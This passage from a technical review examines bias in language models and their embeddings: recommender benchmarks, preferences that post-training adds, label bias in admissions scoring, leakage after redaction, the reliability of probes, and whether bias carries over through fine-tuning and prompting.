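*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measures bias both inside six open models and in their answers. Its benchmark, FairGap, has each model recommend ten films, books or games based on what a user liked before. Each user is described in two prompts that differ in a single sentence, such as "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man". Other pairs contrast users in their 20s with users in their 50s, or Black users with white users.

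The output shift is 0 if the two lists are identical and approaches 1 as they diverge, with the top places counting most. The internal shift compares the vectors for the last token of each prompt at four depths in the model:

internal shift = Σ wₗ × (1 − cos(hₗ, h′ₗ)).

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the two vectors at depth l. The weight wₗ is larger at depths where a probe (a simple classifier trained to test what vectors contain) more accurately identifies the group named in the prompt. The table shows the output shift averaged over the six models and, in brackets, the average correlation between output shift and internal shift across users.

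| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 (0.12) | 0.63 (0.12) | 0.71 (0.22) |
| Books | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.82 (0.07) | 0.84 (0.06) |
| Games | 0.68 (0.12) | 0.58 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.04) |

One sentence about the user often changed most of the list. The distance the vectors moved was a weak predictor of how much the list changed, with correlations from −0.15 to 0.38 for individual models.

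Lu and colleagues also counted the users whose list stayed fairly stable while their vectors moved a lot. In three examples the share was 20% (films and gender, Llama-8B), 33% (books and race, Qwen-7B) and 19% (games and age, Mistral-7B). These shares depend on the cutoffs between a large shift and a small one. When they set both cutoffs at the median for the first example, the two measures disagreed for 48% of users, in one direction or the other, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated measures.

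That is strong evidence against judging the vectors by the answers, at least with this measure. But the size of the internal shift depends heavily on which vector is used. For race and films in Llama-8B, the shift was 0.085 when averaged over the words naming the user's race, 0.003 at the last token, and 0.00007 when averaged over the whole prompt. Its correlation with the output shift was −0.10, 0.29 and 0.17 respectively, so even the sign changed. A developer who averages over a long text will therefore get vectors that barely change when one word about race is changed.

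Some of the output shift may be what any new sentence would cause, since Lu and colleagues report no pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the user's favourite drink. They also didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so FairGap doesn't show that post-training created the mismatch.

The researchers tried to reduce the internal shift directly with a form of concept erasure, removing the direction that separates the average vectors for women and men. In the three cases they measured, the internal shift fell by between 40% and 87%, but the lists for women and men became less alike. In Qwen-32B, the output shift for films rose from 0.36 to 0.76. Erasing part of a vector while the model is still using it to generate text may disrupt that text, and a head trained on the altered vectors could behave quite differently.

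### Preferences that post-training adds

Post-training may be the source of models' preferences between countries, although so far the corpus has been presumed to be the source of bias and post-training a partial remedy. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) presented invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, to seven pairs of base and post-trained models and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also asked which side had acted less justifiably, and kept the 31 scenarios in which the models usually chose the other side in response, as they should. They scored each model's support for China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral.

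The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, indistinguishable from neutral, while the post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved six of the seven families in the direction one would expect from the developer's nationality: away from China for the three Western developers, and towards it for three of the four Chinese ones. But chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The pattern across families is therefore weak evidence, though the change in Qwen is large and hard to dismiss.

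The base models may have had preferences that this test failed to elicit, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. One of their base models, Mistral 7B, gave almost no probability to either permitted answer. Most base models already had the political leanings that Ceron and colleagues studied, so different kinds of bias probably have different origins.

Post-training can also reduce bias in what a model writes. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained ones did. A developer choosing which version to freeze can't assume that either is less biased without testing both on the task at hand.

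### Is a difference in the vectors harmful by itself?

A model that can tell "the user is a woman" from "the user is a man" must represent them differently, and a translation system needs that difference to choose the right pronouns. Lu and colleagues use the term "silent internal bias" for cases where changing the user's gender greatly changes a model's internal representation but barely changes the films it recommends. It is hard to say how either user is worse off, though, when both get much the same films.

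For a recommender that only produces lists, this reply seems sufficient, and the lists are the right thing to test. It is less convincing for a frozen model, because after someone has checked the model's answers, developers may add new heads that use the same vectors for hiring, lending or search. A difference that affected nobody's film list could affect a loan if it helps the new head predict its training labels. Even a small internal shift could matter, because logistic regression can give a large weight to a very small difference between groups, as long as the difference is consistent.

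## How can a frozen model's features lead to unequal decisions?

A head that scores job applicants from frozen vectors can favour men over equally good women in two ways. If the past scores used for training favoured men and the vectors reveal which applicants are men, the head learns to add points for being male. Even if the past scores were fair, changing "she" to "he" in an application can move its vector along a direction that predicts the outcome, which changes the score.

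Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive both routes mathematically and measure them on real university applications.

### An admissions experiment with a known bias

Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy for 2025–26. Each includes a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers scored the applications from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then biased them in favour of men. For each applicant, they drew a random number with mean b and standard deviation 1, and added it to the score if the applicant was a man or subtracted it if the applicant was a woman. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. At b = 1, men gain a point on average and women lose one.

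They embedded the documents with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and kept the first 250 numbers for each of the four document types. They added some structured data but no gender field. For the head, they trained a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, on the corrupted scores without changing the embedding model.

To measure bias they adapted the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) had already applied this method to language models, using applications for teaching jobs, and found moderate race and gender disparities. Isley and colleagues used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns, titles, family terms and gendered organisations. The bias of a head h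 is then

bias(h) = average of [h(male version) − h(female version)],

so a positive number favours men.

A ridge regression predicted applicants' gender from the vectors almost perfectly, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 99.6% on applicants left out of its training data. The AUC is the chance that the regression rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives 50%.

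### How biased labels pass through the features

The first proposition in Isley and colleagues' paper says how much label bias a head inherits. Let B be the number of points that bias adds to an applicant's score, and let π(x) be the probability, judging from the features alone, that applicant x is a man. If B depends on gender and on nothing else in the application, then

bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[B | man] − E[B | woman]) × E[π(male version) − π(female version)].

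Here E means an average, ν is the best possible prediction of the biased scores from the features, and μ is the best possible prediction of the true scores.

The reason is simple. The head can't add b points for men and subtract b for women, because it sees only the features. Its best prediction of the added points is b × π − b × (1 − π), which equals 2bπ − b. Replacing the female version with the male one changes this by 2b times the change in π. In the admissions data π rose by 0.91 on average, and the bias with true scores was −0.64, so

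bias = −0.64 + 2 × b × 0.91.

The predicted bias in favour of men is −0.64 + 1.82b points, which is about 1.18 points at b = 1 and 3.91 at b = 2.5. The measured bias followed this line closely. When the researchers simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men displaced stronger women.

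They repeated the experiment with an open embedding model, mxbai-embed-large-v1. Its vectors predicted gender with an AUC of 98.2%, nearly as high as before, but changing the gender cues raised π by only 0.67. The points due to the labels at b = 1 therefore fell from 1.82 to 1.34. An AUC close to 100% shows that label bias can affect decisions through the model's features, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

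The formula assumes that the judges' prejudice is the same for everyone of a given gender. A judge who marks women down only in engineering would violate that assumption.

### Unequal treatment under fair labels

The −0.64 is the bias of a head trained on the true scores. It rated the male version of an application lower, although nobody had tampered with the labels. The estimate is imprecise (±0.56), but the second proposition explains how such a bias can arise. For a linear head,

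bias = s · w, where w = Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y).

R is the vector of features, Y is the true score, w is the vector of least-squares weights on the features, and s is the average change in the features from the female version to the male one. The bias is zero only if s has no component along w.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Half the applicants are men. The true score is 12 points, plus 2 for each unit of quantitative coursework, plus 1 for experience of public service. Coursework has a variance of 1 and the same distribution for men and women, but 80% of the women and 20% of the men have done public service, regardless of coursework. The two features record coursework and gendered wording (+1 for male, −1 for female), but not public service. Least squares gives wording a weight of −0.3 because it is the only feature that helps predict who has done public service.

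| Feature | Weight | Change from female to male version | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered wording | −0.3 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Quantitative coursework | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A man therefore scores 0.6 points less than a woman with an identical application, even if he has done public service and she hasn't.

Isley and colleagues think something similar caused their −0.64. When they trained the head on a fuller description of each applicant, the bias almost disappeared. With those qualifications held constant, the officers' own scores for men and women differed by only 0.17 points (95% interval −0.07 to 0.41). So the officers probably didn't favour women, and the embeddings had probably lost relevant information. That information could have been lost in the embedding model or when the researchers kept only 250 numbers per document type, and the experiment doesn't show which.

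Economists call this problem omitted variable bias. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, found it in a model trained on 24 million résumés to predict a worker's next job. Replacing workers' full career histories with the model's compressed vectors distorts estimates of the pay gap between men and women with the same history. They prove that the error depends on how the information the vector loses about wages is related to the information it loses about gender, and that the error is zero if the two are unrelated. In the example above, public service is related to both wages and gender, so losing it causes an error. They also show that training the model further to predict wages doesn't reliably remove the error.

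Amazon abandoned an internal hiring system that penalised résumés containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most accounts attribute the penalty to a history of hiring men, but the shift route could also explain it. Isley and colleagues point out that a model whose data lacked some job-relevant information correlated with gender could have behaved the same way.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such shifts inside three open models. They found a direction for expertise by subtracting the average vector of novices' sentences ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from that of experts' sentences. Mentioning a user's gender, race or income often moved the vector along this direction, even when the reading level of the answer hardly changed. The shifts didn't always follow familiar prejudices. For example,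 low-income, Hispanic and Black users had high expertise scores in Gemma-2-9B.

They then pushed the vectors along the direction while the model judged 111 résumés for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B accepted 49.6% of them without a push, 74.6% after a push towards expertise, and 24.8% after a push the other way. Moving the vectors along this direction therefore changes the model's hiring decisions, but the researchers chose the size of the push, so the experiment doesn't show how much a name or a pronoun alone would change them. The model also answered directly, without a separate head.

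### How much of this is pretraining's fault?

In the admissions study, Isley and colleagues added the bias by hand to the scores used as labels, so no stereotype in the pretraining corpus produced the 1.82 points. Pretraining contributed the ability to tell text about a man from text about a woman, which even a model trained on a balanced corpus would need. Removing stereotypes from the corpus would therefore not prevent bias from entering through the labels.

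Pretraining may have more to do with the baseline of −0.64, since it helps determine what information the vectors preserve. But losing information about applicants is a different fault from learning a stereotype, and here the loss disadvantaged men.

A stereotype could enter through the shift s. Suppose that, in the example, the corpus has linked men with mathematics, so that changing the wording from female to male also raises the coursework feature by 0.1. The head corrects for this if it has enough fair examples. With a weight of 2 on coursework, the increase adds 0.2 points for men, but least squares offsets it by changing the weight on wording from −0.3 to −0.4. The total effect of changing the wording is then 2 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.6, the same as without the stereotype.

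Suppose a well-meaning developer deletes the wording feature. The head can no longer make the correction, so men score about 0.2 points higher. A stereotype in frozen vectors need not affect the decisions, but it is more likely to when training data are scarce, when a penalty on large weights prevents a full correction, or when someone has removed the explicit gender signal but not the association.

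### What remains after redaction

Leakage is the degree to which someone can predict a person's group from an embedding, even after removing the explicit cues. Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and gendered words with neutral ones, then embedded the documents again. They could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.3%. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) found leakage in all nine models they tested on synthetic CVs. After similar edits, the accuracy of gender prediction fell from 97–99.5% to 74.5–80.2%.

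Some leakage comes from real differences between applicants. When Isley and colleagues described applicants only by qualifications admissions staff considered relevant, they could still predict gender with an AUC of 61.7%. Any useful description of these applicants would probably reveal a little about their gender.

Clues to a person's gender can also come from the model that wrote the text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, using 40 names for each profile and changing nothing else. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns, turning "Beraterin" (a female consultant) into "Berater". Classifiers could still reliably identify the résumés written for women from small differences in the choice of neutral words with similar meanings. Differences between Turkish and German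 names left a much weaker trace. The classifiers used weighted word counts and no embeddings, so these clues were in the text before any frozen model processed it.

Redaction is also hard to audit. A correspondence test changes only the cues that redaction removes, so the male and female versions of an application become identical and the measured bias must be zero, even if biased labels still raise men's average score relative to women's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the redacted features still give men an average π of 0.6 and women 0.4. By the same algebra as before, biased labels with b = 1 then raise men's average score relative to women's by 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 points.

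### Four remedies compared

Isley and colleagues tried four ways to keep the head from inheriting the label bias.

| Remedy | What it does | Bias in the correspondence test |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes gender cues from the text before embedding | Zero by construction |
| Orthogonalization | Makes every feature uncorrelated with gender | Moderate |
| Marginalization | Averages the scores of the male and female versions | Zero by construction |
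| Rubric features | Replaces the embedding with criteria chosen by experts | Close to zero |

Orthogonalization aims to make the features independent of gender. If it fully succeeds, decisions based on those features cannot depend on gender, so men and women must be admitted at the same rate. This outcome, called demographic parity, penalises whichever group is better qualified. In the simulations, orthogonalized models admitted weaker applicants overall than the rubric models did.

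Marginalization generally did better than the other attempts to remove gender from the embeddings, probably because the head still trains on text with clear gender cues. Those cues absorb most of the label bias, and the averaging then cancels them. But averaging also cancels useful information. In the example with public service, it removes the only clue to that experience and underrates women by a mean of 0.3 points. In the admissions data, marginalized models admitted far fewer women than rubric models and chose a less well-prepared class.

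The researchers developed a rubric of 396 items with the admissions staff. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, including grades in particular courses, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model read each document and filled in the values. Across the whole range of b, the rubric models selected the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

Adding the embeddings back to the rubric improved predictions of the biased scores and worsened predictions of the true ones. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains how extra information can do harm. A developer should exclude a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. For example, if two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives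 in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests would use the address to rate that person as a higher risk.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because its items came partly from the guide that officers use to produce the scores. But a separate check supports the result: among students who enrolled in 2024, the rubric models also picked those with higher first-year grades in quantitative courses. Still, all the evidence comes from one programme, and the rubric depends on a language model to read the documents. Most of the items the model extracted barely changed between the male and female versions, but some changed more.

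A rubric also doesn't protect against bias involving something it records. Isley and colleagues tested this by adding points for degrees in business, economics and engineering, which more men than women held. The correspondence test still showed almost no bias. But the head could give weight to those degrees directly, and as the advantage grew, the quality of the class eventually fell below what models using the ordinary embeddings achieved.

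### When to trust a probe

The AUCs of 99.6% and 81.3% come from probes, and interpretability researchers often warn against overinterpreting probe results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers of a model may never use a property that a probe can detect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions, so accuracy alone can't show which direction the model uses.

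These objections matter less for frozen features. A linear probe is the same kind of classifier as a linear head, so if a probe can extract gender from the vectors, a head can too. Whether the head uses gender depends on the labels it is trained on, and a correspondence test on the finished head can help detect this.

A sufficiently flexible probe can score highly by fitting noise, which is why the admissions study tested its probe on new applicants. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes another safeguard, the control task. The researcher assigns a random label to each word, trains the probe on those labels and subtracts the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If the difference is small, the probe is mostly memorising.

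A high probing score may also reflect little of what the model learned. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) probed models on a dataset of 396,347 biographies and measured how much the models' vectors helped compress a list of the subjects' genders. They compared each model with a copy that had random weights. In some layers, the random copy revealed gender more readily than the trained model. Stereotyping and the amount of gender information in the vectors can also change in opposite directions. One debiasing method improved BERT-base, an older model, on three bias benchmarks but slightly raised its gender compression, from 23.47 to 24.63.

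Low probe scores are harder to interpret. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) offers a theory of them. Hai and Li probed six open models for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named a group, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC was 1.0 in all 24 cases. When only 30% of sentences named a group, the AUC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

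The theory gives the best AUC that any classifier could reach. Let q be the share of texts that contain a group cue, D the distance between the two groups' vectors relative to their spread, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

AUC = q² Φ(D/√2) + 2q(1 − q) Φ(D/(2√2)) + (1 − q)²/2.

The three terms cover pairs of texts in which both, one or neither contain a cue. In these models the groups were so far apart that both values of Φ were almost 1. With q = 0.3 the maximum is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or 0.755, and the real probes came fairly close to it. Under the formula, any large D gives a perfect score on sentences that all name a group, so such a score can't rank models.

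Sample size also limits what an audit can detect. Even if the vectors contain no information about the group, the AUC on n held-out texts, half from each group, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts that is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 is indistinguishable from chance. With 300 texts, an audit can reliably detect something only if at least 5 or 6% of them contain a cue. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below this threshold as "underpowered", because it is not evidence that the model is unbiased.

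Their formula assumes that texts without a cue carry no information about the group, but they found that this isn't quite true. They trained a gender probe on sentences about men and women, then applied it to sentences without a gender cue, such as ones about a "person" in a given profession. The probe separated male-dominated professions from female-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The test covered only 16 professions, but the result suggests that the directions for gender and occupation overlap. A head that gives weight to occupation could then respond to a pronoun, as in the example where male wording raised the coursework feature.

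The result also depends on which layer is probed. In Hai and Li's mixed texts, the group was never easiest to detect in the last layer, while Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found gender most compressible there. The two studies used different texts and measures, so an auditor should probe the same layer, with the same pooling, that the deployed head uses.

### Are groups encoded linearly?

A linear head can use a group difference only if a weighted sum of the features reveals it. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) tested this by comparing linear probes with small neural networks across many models and eight datasets. The linear probes did slightly better overall, so a linear probe is enough for most groups. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that information about race and ethnicity is spread over many internal units. That is compatible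 with a linear encoding, because a weighted sum can combine many units.

However, the neural networks did better on Jigsaw, a large set of online comments, and with the vectors of Llama-3.2-1B. On tweets labelled for African American English, OpenAI's embeddings did no better than guessing, although they were generally the strongest on the other datasets. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the last layer may not retain information about dialect. But training failed to converge for many models on that dataset, so the vectors may contain dialect information that the probes did not detect. Inconsistent labels may also have lowered the scores on the hate-speech datasets.

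In Hai and Li's tests on real models, neural networks and another nonlinear method usually did worse than linear probes because they need more training data, so more flexible probes don't solve the problem of small samples. Nonlinear heads are also at risk when the encoding is linear. In the admissions study, random forests trained on the embeddings reproduced the label bias too.

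## Does bias in a pretrained model carry over after fine-tuning or prompting?

In the admissions experiment, the bias in favour of men came from labels that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes already in a pretrained model also carry over when a developer adapts it. If they do, repairing one popular model would improve every system built on it; otherwise, the effort is better spent on the data for each task. Most studies of fine-tuning have found little transfer, while a large study of prompting found a great deal. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies changed and what they correlated.

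### The missing correlation in word embeddings

Early work on debiasing word embeddings assumed that applications using them would become fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and made many versions with more or less bias. For some versions, they removed up to 5% of the training text, either sentences that fitted a stereotype ("She was a talented housekeeper") or sentences that went against it. For others, they adjusted the finished vectors, pushing pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them together.

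They ran the word embedding association test on each version and then trained an application on the embeddings, which stayed frozen. The applications were coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection in English and in Spanish. They measured extrinsic bias as the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's detections that are correct) or recall (the share of real cases it finds).

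The association score did not correlate consistently with the gap across tasks, languages and methods. In coreference, the two rose together for word2vec but not for fastText. In English hate speech detection, a higher association score went with a larger recall gap when the researchers had adjusted the vectors, but with a smaller gap when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition.

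The word2vec result is the easiest to explain, because the association test and the coreference task both depend on words for careers. Moving "she" closer to "farmer" directly helps a system work out that "she" is the farmer in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". It is much less clear why a link between women and family words should affect how well a system detects abuse of women.

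### Weaknesses of intrinsic measures

A missing correlation can also mean that the intrinsic measure is poor. The association test's results depend on which words are in its lists and how common those words are. In an existing Spanish version, almost all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" and "escultura". Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the scores partly reflected grammar, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rewrite the lists.

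*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even in coreference, embeddings with an association score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a 0-to-1 score combining precision and recall.

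Intrinsic and extrinsic measures need to concern the same bias for a comparison to mean anything, but if they also use the same dataset, they may agree because of the dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was computed on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

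Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 newer models, whose word vectors depend on context. They found no dependable correlation between bias measured in a model and bias measured in its performance on a task, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy test data. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that such a correlation should not be expected. For example, a model could link "nurse" closely with women and still recognise male nurses' biographies as reliably as female nurses'. Bias therefore doesn't inevitably carry over, but this argument doesn't establish how often it does.

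### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, changed the model instead of correlating scores and reached a more hopeful result. They used RoBERTa, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Developers typically adapt such models by fine-tuning, according to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021).

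Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while penalising bias. They then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole model on a second task or dataset without any penalty. For hate speech, the aim was to stop the classifier from flagging harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim", so training minimised

classification error + α × Σ φ(w, x)²,

where φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction for text x when the identity word w is removed, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

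The table gives their bias score on a large set of template sentences. The score is the sum of the distances between each identity group's false positive rate and the overall rate. GHC is a set of posts from the social network Gab, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| Treatment | GHC, then more GHC | Stormfront, then GHC | GHC, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only, no penalty | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
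| Both stages, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both stages, penalty in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

When both stages used the same dataset, the benefit of the bias penalty clearly lasted through the second round of training. When the datasets differed, most of the improvement came from the extra training, and the penalty's contribution was smaller than the variation between runs. Penalising bias during the final training worked best in all three cases.

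The method did worse on gender. A coreference system trained directly had a gap of 8.0 points between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. Training it first on occupation prediction raised the gap to 10.5 points without debiasing and 9.3 with it. Keeping the debiased model frozen in the second stage reduced bias in only one of three transfers and made all three classifiers less accurate.

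These experiments show that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase an earlier change. They are only indirect evidence for the bias transfer hypothesis, because the penalty acted while the model was learning from labelled examples, and a stereotype learned in pretraining may behave differently.

### Replacing the pretrained model

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the hypothesis and tested it more directly, also with RoBERTa. In their first task, a classifier read an online biography with the pronouns removed and chose the person's occupation from 28 options. Its training data came from a collection of over 400,000 biographies. They measured extrinsic bias as the ratio of true positive rates for people who use "she" and people who use "he". For example, the classifier recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

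The second task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The bias measure compared how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Jewish", with how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments overall.

To measure intrinsic bias, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave "she" and "he" in sentences such as "[pronoun] is a [occupation]", adjusting for each pronoun's probability when the occupation was hidden. For identity terms, they had the model complete sentences about a person from the group each term names and measured how negative the 20 most probable words were.

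The researchers then altered the model before fine-tuning it by adding random noise to its word embeddings, subtracting the directions associated with gender at various strengths, or replacing the pretrained weights with random ones. These changes affected the model's intrinsic bias a great deal but the occupation classifier's bias very little. With random weights, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the bias across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with that of the ordinary model. With the gender directions subtracted at 50 times the standard strength, the correlation was 0.96.

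One objection to the subtraction result is that methods of this kind can improve a bias score without removing the association, because they leave a word's nearest neighbours unchanged. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had avoided them for this reason. The objection doesn't apply to random weights, which contain no stereotypes, so a classifier that starts from them can only have learned its bias from the biographies.

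### What the regression credits to the task data

In the unaltered model, intrinsic and extrinsic bias did correlate, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that the same cultural patterns were present in both the pretraining corpus and the task data. For the occupation task they therefore fitted

log(ratio of true positive rates) = β₀ + β₁ × intrinsic bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + adjustments for model and template.

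Reducing intrinsic bias by as much as debiasing did for nurses changed the ratio by only 0.5%, while a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio. The gap was smaller in the toxicity results. A typical difference in intrinsic bias (one standard deviation) went with a 3.7% rise in false alarms, and a 10% rise in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic went with a 6.3% rise.

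The regression is suggestive but has two weaknesses. Its 6,020 observations for the occupation task reuse the same 28 occupations, so they are far from independent. Also, when the researchers balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the pretrained classifier's bias hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). The share of women therefore seems to be a proxy for something else, probably the way biographies describe men and women, which balancing the numbers doesn't change.

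### Two sufficient sources

Another experiment shows that pretraining still matters. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment containing an identity term from the toxicity training data, then tested which terms the resulting classifier over-flagged. The table shows how closely its pattern of over-flagging correlated with the ordinary classifier's.

| | Training data with identity terms | Training data without them |
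|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pretrained model flagged the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that it learned this from the word's use as an insult on the web. A model without pretraining learned much the same bias from even a few mentions of the word in the task data. The bias disappeared only when the model had neither the pretraining nor those mentions.

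This table largely explains why so many interventions fail. If the pretraining corpus and the task data both contain the same bias, removing it from only one still leaves the model exposed to it through the other. An experimenter who cleans only the model or only the task data may therefore conclude that the part they cleaned doesn't matter.

Other experiments support a causal role for the pretrained model. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that image classifiers could keep biases from pretraining even after fine-tuning on data without those biases. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of a small language model of an older type also changed the model's downstream bias.

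### Summaries with the wrong nationality

Bias transfer is easier to see when the system writes text. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took Wikipedia biographies that state a person's nationality and replaced the person's name with one from another country. When they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to "Naoki Tsukahara", a summariser wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the article still described him as an athlete from France.

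This summariser was BART, a pretrained model, fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The researchers measured the pretrained model's intrinsic bias by having it complete "[Name] is a citizen of" and counting how often it gave the country associated with the name. It did so for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of names from the Americas. Across countries, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the rate of wrong nationalities in the summaries. The correlation was similar for another model, PEGASUS, and above 0.9 when they fine-tuned BART on either of two other news collections.

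The errors also depended on how much of BART the researchers trained.

| What fine-tuning changed | American names | European names | Asian names | African names | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 12.9% |
| Small added modules | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| Last layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

Training fewer weights left fewer errors, whereas it should have left more if fine-tuning simply overwrote the biases of pretraining. With only the last layer trained, the summariser copied longer passages from the article, which gave it fewer chances to invent anything. The version with added modules copied slightly less than the fully trained one, so copying doesn't explain its improvement.

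A likely reason is that XSum is noisy, and models trained on it tend to add facts that the article doesn't contain. Full fine-tuning may teach this habit more thoroughly. If so, the task data determine how often the summariser invents a nationality, and pretraining determines which one. The cleaner news collections lowered the error rate without changing which countries had the most errors, which fits this explanation.

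Ladhak and colleagues did not alter the associations in the pretrained model, so their evidence for the link is correlational. They also point out that Korean or Vietnamese names may indicate one country more clearly than Spanish or Swahili names do, which could explain the result without a stereotype about Asian people.

### Prompting

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple argued in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) that the results on fine-tuning had encouraged a dangerous belief that bias in pretrained models doesn't matter. They studied prompting in Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, mostly in post-trained versions.

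Their main task used the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, each of which has two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them the grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to, and in the other half it could be either person. For each of 40 occupations, the bias is

(rate at which the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male) − (rate when it is female).

If a model picks "carpenter" in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", the bias is 30 percentage points. The researchers measured this both from the model's plain continuation of the text, which gives what they call intrinsic bias, and from its answers to multiple-choice questions, with or without worked examples in the prompt.

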